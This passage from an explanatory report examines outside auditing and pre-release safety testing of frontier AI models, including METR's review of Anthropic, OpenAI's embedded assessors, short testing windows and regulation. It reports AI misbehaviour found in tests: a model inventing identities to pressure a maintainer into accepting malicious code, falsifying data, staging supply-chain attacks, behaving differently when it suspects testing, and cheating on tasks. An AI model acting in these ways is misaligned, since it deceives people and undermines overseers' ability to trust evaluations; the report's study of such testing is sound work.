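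Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with checkable answers) about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The best public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included.

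METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. An outside judgement is useful because impressions inside Anthropic differ so much. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they were right, a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

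METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

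The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have discovered how differently they described the same evidence.

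Readers have to take much of the rest on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included key measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of what might slow the work down. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

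Anthropic's reason is plausible, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the same rule would let a company remove embarrassing evidence, and outsiders could not tell which kind of redaction they were looking at. METR's main protection was its right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe.

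Anthropic also withdrew one of METR's planned checks before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. An auditor at AAL-2 or above would need to be able to finish such a check, because a company could otherwise stop any inquiry that was going badly for it.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

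OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026 and calls their staff *embedded assessors*, since they work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the descriptions of their tasks:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Released and unreleased models, training data, and monitoring records |
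| Goodfire | What goes on inside a model during training | Access to the internals of models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Saved versions of the model, and records of training and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, and safety case documents |

The assignments differ in how much they resemble an audit. Apollo Research is checking four specific claims that evidence could prove false, for example that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Goodfire's assignment is closer to consulting, because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. This may do more good than an audit would.

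The rules below come mostly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes.

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce may tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI chooses which tests and records an assessor sees, the sample isn't random, so even thousands of records without a failure would not establish an upper limit on the failure rate.

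Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They can publish what they learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and no record showed it, Apollo Research could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

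Transluce takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report and has the power to delay a release.

**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods before someone can move between conflicting jobs.

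**Publication.** OpenAI may ask assessors to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo Research to remove something merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident. Under Transluce's terms, a warning about a model like that would reach the board but not the public.

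In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

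The criticism is fair, but the terms are better than they were a year earlier. The sample contracts OpenAI published in November 2025 made the agreement itself and any results from unreleased models confidential, and required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Assessors can now explain what they were not allowed to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to discuss the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

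Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### Testing by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models without charging the developer. Their staff with security clearance can also compare a model's answers on weapons with classified information that a private assessor may not see.

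Outside assessors' work has led to repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way of hijacking the AI could take over the user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

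Testing can also be risky. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by a British institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Government institutes need a company's permission to see an unreleased model unless the law gives them a right to it. They can test published weights without permission. In September 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that agents built on the most secure one were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as leading American models were. The finding may well be right, but CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which wants American AI to succeed abroad. A public institute doesn't depend on the company's money, but it may face political pressure.

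### Who pays and who grants access

In most industries, the company being audited pays the auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and limited the other services those auditors could sell to their clients.

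OpenAI offers to pay its assessors and says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to report favorable findings, but an assessor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

An assessor that refuses payment still depends on companies for access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such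 ties would probably have to step aside.

The objection about authority seems the strongest. In at least some cases, friendships did not stop METR from reporting critical findings, but even an evaluator with complete integrity could not have finished the check that Anthropic withdrew. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Some people could therefore see an evaluator as too close to the companies while others see it as too hostile to them.

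Reformers have several answers, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

- **Cooling-off periods** keep people from assessing a company shortly before or after working there. During METR's November assessment, one member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic. The person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. A waiting period would be a firmer safeguard, but few people have the necessary skills, so it would also make assessors harder to find.
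- **Public funding**, or a fund that all developers have to pay into, would stop companies from choosing an auditor they expect to be lenient, provided somebody else assigned the auditor. It would not open any doors, so auditors would also need a legal right to information.
- **Accreditation** would let an outside body check whether auditors are competent and remove those who are not. Robot test houses already work this way. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, as well as an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board created after Enron. Accreditation needs agreed methods to check against, though, and many tests of AI models are only a few months old.

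Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard terms of engagement. If every developer had to accept the same rules on redaction and access, an assessor could insist on them without seeming unusually demanding.

### The White House deadlines

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, outside auditing is becoming a public promise. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they accepted in December:

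| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 (31 December) | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 (31 December) | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 (31 December) | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance |

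The promises are voluntary, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. They set no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet its deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. The auditor might then have nothing to audit against for a month, because the minimum standards are not due until the end of January. Each company also writes its own standards, so a developer with weak standards could pass its audit more easily than one with strict standards.

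The listed commitments don't settle who counts as an auditor or what the public will learn. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of fulfilling the accord. Those assessments could produce valuable evidence, but each covers a narrow subject rather than the whole company.

### What happened under New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires audits of software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions but sets few conditions for those audits. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

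The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

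For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might be ignoring it. The researchers call this situation *null compliance*.

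Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them. The published audits may therefore make hiring software in general look fairer than it is.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a later report by the New York State Comptroller's office, also pointed to weak enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools also failed to reach the right place.

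The law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation, and the accord has none. The accord has the advantage of covering six well-known companies, so outsiders know which ones promised an audit. But those companies can decide what the auditor examines and what the public sees, which could still lead to a similar result. If one of them publishes nothing next spring, outsiders won't know whether its auditor found no problems, is still working or was not allowed to report.

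## Why does testing get cut short in competitive markets?

Even with good access to a new model, outside assessors need time to test it. AI developers often give them about a week, which many assessors consider too short. A developer that allows more time may lose customers to a rival that releases first, so each company has a reason to test less than it would without competitors.

### How long outside testers get

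*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing times that developers and testers have made public. The table below shows one tester or group per model from that list, plus GPT-6 Astra, whose figure comes from OpenAI's system card. The working days are approximate.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red teamers | About ten weeks before launch | 50 |
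| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
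| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 |

The usual benchmark is at least 20 working days, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests for most large-scale risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. In the table, only the GPT-4o testers clearly had that long. METR came close with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release and studied for three. Half of the twelve tests lasted a working week or less.

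Individual entries in this list could be wrong, because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research and a person spot-checked it. The list also leaves out every model whose testers did not publish how long testing took, and those tests could have been longer or shorter than the published ones. For example, METR (2026) describes the access OpenAI gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how long the evaluation took. When a member of the British parliament asked which companies' models AISI had received before release, a minister replied that the government gives no running commentary on this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

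The entries also describe different kinds of work. Running a fixed set of biology questions takes less time than designing experiments to test whether a model deceives people. Testers with seven days of access may not spend all seven testing, and the developer may change the model during that time. For example, Apollo Research received a second version of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. Developers also test their own models, sometimes for much longer. OpenAI's first warning about Astra came 27 days before the release.

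The table shows no steady decline in testing time since 2024. METR had six days with o1-preview and, a year later, three weeks with GPT-5. The case that testing has become shorter rests mostly on testers' memories of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

In an April 2025 Financial Times report, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models for it said they now got days for evaluations that used to take months. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* mentions the report, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises it. They had six months to test GPT-4, and some of its worrying abilities came to light only after two months. Someone testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

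The sources said o3's testers would get less than a week, but METR had at least 15 days with the same model. Both can be true if OpenAI gave some testers much more time than others. Johannes Heidecke, a safety manager at OpenAI, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that he credited automation for this.

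In July 2026, some testers made the same complaint about the whole industry, telling Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

Testing times were no better in autumn 2026, when Apollo Research had three days with Astra and AISI also reported limited time. AISI then had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this may have been a single decision rather than a new policy. Anthropic reports that METR did test its new models, and that the results supported Anthropic's own view of how much the models could speed up AI research.

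### What a short test misses

Testers can repeat a test many times in three days. In one of Apollo Research's experiments, Astra worked on a simulated research task and falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Although 10,000 runs are plenty by the arithmetic of clean records described earlier, Apollo Research said that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often mentioned being tested and the testers had little time.

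With more time, testers could have investigated whether the suspicion explained the good behaviour. They might have built a more realistic version of the task, seen how Astra reacted, and built another. People have to come up with ideas and check them, so faster computers speed up this work only a little. Apollo Research had faced the same problem with Opus 4.6. It gave no formal assessment of the model because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time.

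AISI's tests of Astra also left open whether the model would carry out attacks that it thought could hurt people. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra showed such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out access more explicitly. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and it may have attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt. AISI was still running experiments on this when it reported its findings to OpenAI. It published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the public release.

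Some dangerous abilities also take a long time to appear within a single run. In OpenAI's browser test, described earlier, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official version. A test that ended after a day would have found neither attack.

A rushed schedule can also leave testers with a different version from the one released. The Financial Times' sources complained that OpenAI had evaluated less advanced versions than the ones it released. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and its own red teamers confirmed that the final version blocked the serious cyber jailbreaks they knew of. AISI could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the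 public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

### Where the time pressure comes from

Companies watch each other's release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 within 45 minutes of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to the personal blog *Working Notes* (2026). That is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't prove that either company cut its tests short, because a company can hold a finished model until its rival releases one. The Financial Times' sources gave more direct evidence, saying that OpenAI was hurrying to stay ahead of competitors such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

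Frequent releases leave less room for long tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the Opus 4.6 system card, puts the time between Anthropic's releases at a month or two. A test of 20 working days takes four weeks, half or all of that time. A developer could still allow four weeks by testing one model while building the next, but each model would then reach customers later.

Investors may add to the pressure, since a start-up that has promised a product by a certain date may need the launch to raise its next round of funding. There is little public evidence that an investor's deadline has shortened a particular test. The lawsuit against Figure AI, which alleges that the company put a quick launch ahead of safety, comes closest, but no court has ruled on the claim.

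The money and time that testing takes are better documented. Axios reports that larger tests use so much computing power that some are becoming too expensive to build. In the browser test, Astra could use up to 64 helper agents at once, and the two attempts took 41 hours. People then have to interpret the results. METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

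OpenAI handles frequent releases by automating tests. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, every covered model goes through automated evaluations before release. OpenAI does slower work, such as laboratory studies and expert red teaming, when its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. If a model scores below the warning levels on the automated tests, the group may recommend no further action. This saves time, but dangers that the automated tests were not designed to find could go unexamined.

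Limited access further reduces how much testers can do in a short test. According to Axios, testers often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a thorough evaluation. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, but had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them.

Testers also have too few people and too little money to test every model at once. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, CAISI, was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure may cover several years, but the gap is still large. An institute whose staff were busy testing three other models would gain little from four weeks of access to a new one.

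Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tests are short and access is limited because testers depend on companies' goodwill. Tests would be less rushed if they started earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company named no partner and set no terms at the time. The embedded assessments described in the previous section followed two months later.

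OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided this does not raise the overall risk. Its 2025 framework also requires the company to first confirm the facts rigorously, then announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the minimum it sets depends on the least careful rival's safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a rival at 40. The condition would let OpenAI drop to 41, or to 21 if the rival later dropped to 20. The requirement not to raise the overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. The clause covers safeguards, not testing time, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

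### A two-company example

Two companies can both test too little even though both would gain from testing more. In a simple example with invented numbers, each company chooses between a short test and a long one. The first to release earns 100, and the other earns nothing. If they release together, each earns 50. A product has a 10% chance of a serious failure after a short test and a 2% chance after a long one. A failure costs the company that made the product L.

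Suppose L is 100. If both companies test briefly, each earns 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 40 on average. The other results follow in the same way:

| | The rival tests briefly | The rival tests for longer |
|---|---|---|
| **The company tests briefly** | 40 | 90 |
| **The company tests for longer** | −2 | 48 |

If the rival tests briefly, the company earns 40 with a short test and −2 with a longer one. If the rival tests for longer, the company earns 90 with a short test and 48 with a longer one. Both therefore test briefly and earn 40, although each would earn 48 if both tested for longer. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

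A large enough L changes the choice. Against a rival that tests briefly, the long test is better if

−0.02L > 50 − 0.1L

and against a rival that tests for longer, it is better if

50 − 0.02L > 100 − 0.1L

Both inequalities simplify to 0.08L > 50, so the long test pays only when a failure would cost the company more than 625, over six times what it could earn by being first.

The 50 in that condition is what a company gains by releasing first instead of at the same time as its rival, and the 0.08 is how much the longer test lowers the chance of failure. Changing either makes a big difference:

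- **A smaller prize for being first.** If the first company earned 60 and the second 40, releasing first would gain only 10. The long test would then pay once L exceeded 125.
- **A less useful test.** If the longer test only cut the chance of failure from 10% to 8%, L would have to exceed 2,500. A company has less reason to wait for tests that a model can recognise or cheat on.
- **Harm to other people.** L covers only what the company itself loses. If a failure did 1,000 worth of harm and the company paid for a fifth of it, L would be 200, and both companies would still test briefly. Liability law affects how large that share is.

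The example assumes that the slower company still releases its product, although it earns nothing and might have to pay for a failure. If it could cancel the release instead, it would stop copying a hasty rival once L exceeded 500.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a more general race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus its level of care. The less care the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

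"Racing to the Precipice," which models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, finds that adding teams can make a disaster more likely. So can greater hostility between teams, meaning that each is more afraid of the others winning. More surprisingly, the danger can also grow when teams know more about each other's skill. This may be because a team that knows a rival is close behind can see exactly how much care it has to give up to stay ahead.

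Their model describes one decisive race, while AI developers currently release one system after another. Repeated releases make cooperation easier, because a company can offer to test for longer if its rivals do the same. It has to know how long they test, so publishing testing times seems useful, even if publishing how far ahead each company is could make the race worse.

### The argument for releasing early

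A product can be safer in the long run if its maker releases it sooner. Real users do things no tester thought of, and earlier sections gave several examples, such as Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses. More weeks in a laboratory only delay the discovery of faults that laboratory testing would not reveal.

This argument is especially strong for household robots. Makers need data from real homes to train and test a learned policy, because no laboratory has as many kinds of stairs, pets and clutter.

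Some arithmetic supports the makers. Suppose a robot has a fault that appears in one home out of 200. A trial in 50 homes would miss it with a probability of

0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

With robots in 1,000 homes, the chance of missing a fault that affects about one home in 200 is below 1%, but the fault would appear in about five homes. That is acceptable if the fault makes the robot drop a plate, but not if it makes the robot fall on a toddler. A maker can get some of the same data with less risk by paying volunteers, limiting the robot's speed and force, and having a trained person with a stop control in the room. Such testing is slower and more expensive than selling the robots and waiting for complaints.

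Delaying a release can also lead to deaths and injuries. Waymo's crash figures, given earlier, imply that its cars have about one fewer crash causing serious injury or death per five million miles than human drivers. If a similar fleet that would drive four million miles a week were delayed by four weeks, human drivers covering those 16 million miles would have about three more such crashes. This assumes that the new fleet is as safe as Waymo's current one, which the company runs the test to find out.

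Companies can't rely on learning from release when the first failure could do irreversible damage. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update that made its chatbot flattering, but a developer couldn't undo an epidemic that its model had helped cause. OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be immediate or have no feasible remedy, so for these dangers users' experience can't replace tests before release.

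A company can learn how a model performs outside the laboratory without releasing it to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had grown so much. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and planned to use what it learned in later releases. This gave Anthropic some of the experience of a public launch, with far fewer people in a position to misuse the model.

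### Companies that waited

Companies sometimes delay a wide release despite competition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes how the company first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government. OpenAI also delayed Astra because of its hacking abilities and then released it in stages, according to The Next Web (2026). Both delays lasted only weeks.

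OpenAI's pause in September 2026 went further because it also stopped development. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. An 11-day halt is a substantial delay for a company in a close race. Because the halt followed a failure, it shows that OpenAI will stop to fix a known problem, but not that it will wait to look for unknown ones.

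On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

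The six-week delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. But the estimate does not measure what Anthropic might gain in security and alignment, the delay's stated purpose. Those gains could make the delay worthwhile even if dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon.

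If only one company delays a model for safety testing, its rivals can overtake it. A rule that made every company wait would remove this disadvantage. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026) proposes a legal minimum of 10 days of safety testing before internal use, perhaps rising to 90. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model, and its staff could then use the model only for safety testing until that period ended. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when the new model was needed to stop a harmful one.

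In the two-company example, such a rule would rule out the short test, and both companies would earn 48 instead of 40. Ten calendar days is about a third of the EU's 20 working days, but the proposed wait would begin before a company's own staff could use the model for other work. A company could still wait ten days and test very little, so the auditor would have to check what testers did in that time. The rule would also bind only developers in the lawmakers' jurisdiction, and those developers might press for an exemption as soon as a foreign rival pulled ahead.

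## Why do law and legal preparation come after the product?

A legal minimum for testing would bind every competing company, but lawmakers seldom agree on one before the product is on sale. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, customers and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the *Collingridge dilemma*. The related *pacing problem* is that technology develops faster than the law that should govern it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by the American law professor Gary Marchant and two others, made that term widely known.

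### Where the years go

Regulators usually need to know about a hazard before they can write a detailed rule for it, but a new kind of robot has no accident record. The European Commission, for example, considers accident data from at least the preceding four years when it decides which machines need an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

Lawmakers also leave most of the technical detail behind European machinery law to standards bodies, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. These bodies' committees work by consensus. The last revision of the industrial robot standard took nearly eight years, and the first standard for robots that must balance to stay upright may not appear before 2028.

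Legislation also takes years. Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows that the Commission proposed the EU's new Machinery Regulation on 21 April 2021 and that the member states adopted it on 22 May 2023. It applies from 20 January 2027, almost six years after the proposal. The Commission also proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, with no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and lawmakers had to add those rules during the negotiations.

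### Medicines and aircraft

No company may sell a new medicine or airliner until a regulator has approved it. These approval systems are still consistent with the pacing problem, because both began after the products were in use. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing whether it was toxic, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the test, and officials could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In response, Congress passed a law the following year requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

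That law was in force in 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety. While she waited, doctors abroad found that the drug caused severe birth defects, and it never went on general sale in the United States. Because the law required the company to prove that its drug was safe, Kelsey could withhold approval without knowing about this hazard.

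If an aircraft has a feature that existing rules do not cover, the American aviation regulator can write *special conditions* for that design and refuse approval until the maker meets them. A regulator with this power over humanoid robots could ask for evidence about falls before the standard for balancing robots is ready.

Rules can be in place before a particular hazard appears if they require the maker to prove that a product is safe and allow an official to refuse approval. This works best when there is an agreed way to prove safety. Medicine has clinical trials, which often take years, and a pill stays the same while researchers test it. AI models are harder to test because developers may change them every few weeks and some models can detect when they are being tested.

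Approval can also fail. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own staff do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

### What binds companies now

Most current rules for robots and AI models require a company to assess risks and document its work, but few require anyone else's approval.

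| Rule | Applies from | Main duty before release | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | For the most capable models, test them and reduce large-scale risks | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
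| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Assess risks, prepare a technical file and declare conformity | For some machines |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Manage risks, test the system and assess conformity | For a few uses |
| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products other than machinery | 2 August 2028 | The same, alongside the product's own safety law | Depends on the product |

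The first published text of the Machinery Regulation gave the wrong starting date, 14 January 2027, because of a miscalculation. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the EU corrected the date within a week, but some summaries give the wrong one.

Makers can assess most machines themselves, but the regulation requires an outside assessor for six categories. Two of these concern safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One covers separate safety components, and the other covers machines with such a system built in, where the assessor has to examine only that system. Makers may assess machines on a second list themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If a standard is late, a maker may therefore have to hire an assessor.

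The term "self-evolving" is open to interpretation. Suppose a camera system uses a neural network to detect people and stop a robot. If the network keeps learning at the customer's site, the rule clearly applies. If the network is frozen after training, the maker could argue that its behaviour no longer evolves. Intertek (2025), a test house, argues that the rule covers both cases, regardless of when the learning took place. This is not an official interpretation, and Intertek would gain business from it. It makes sense for safety, though, because engineers can't list all the mistakes a network might make, even when it is frozen.

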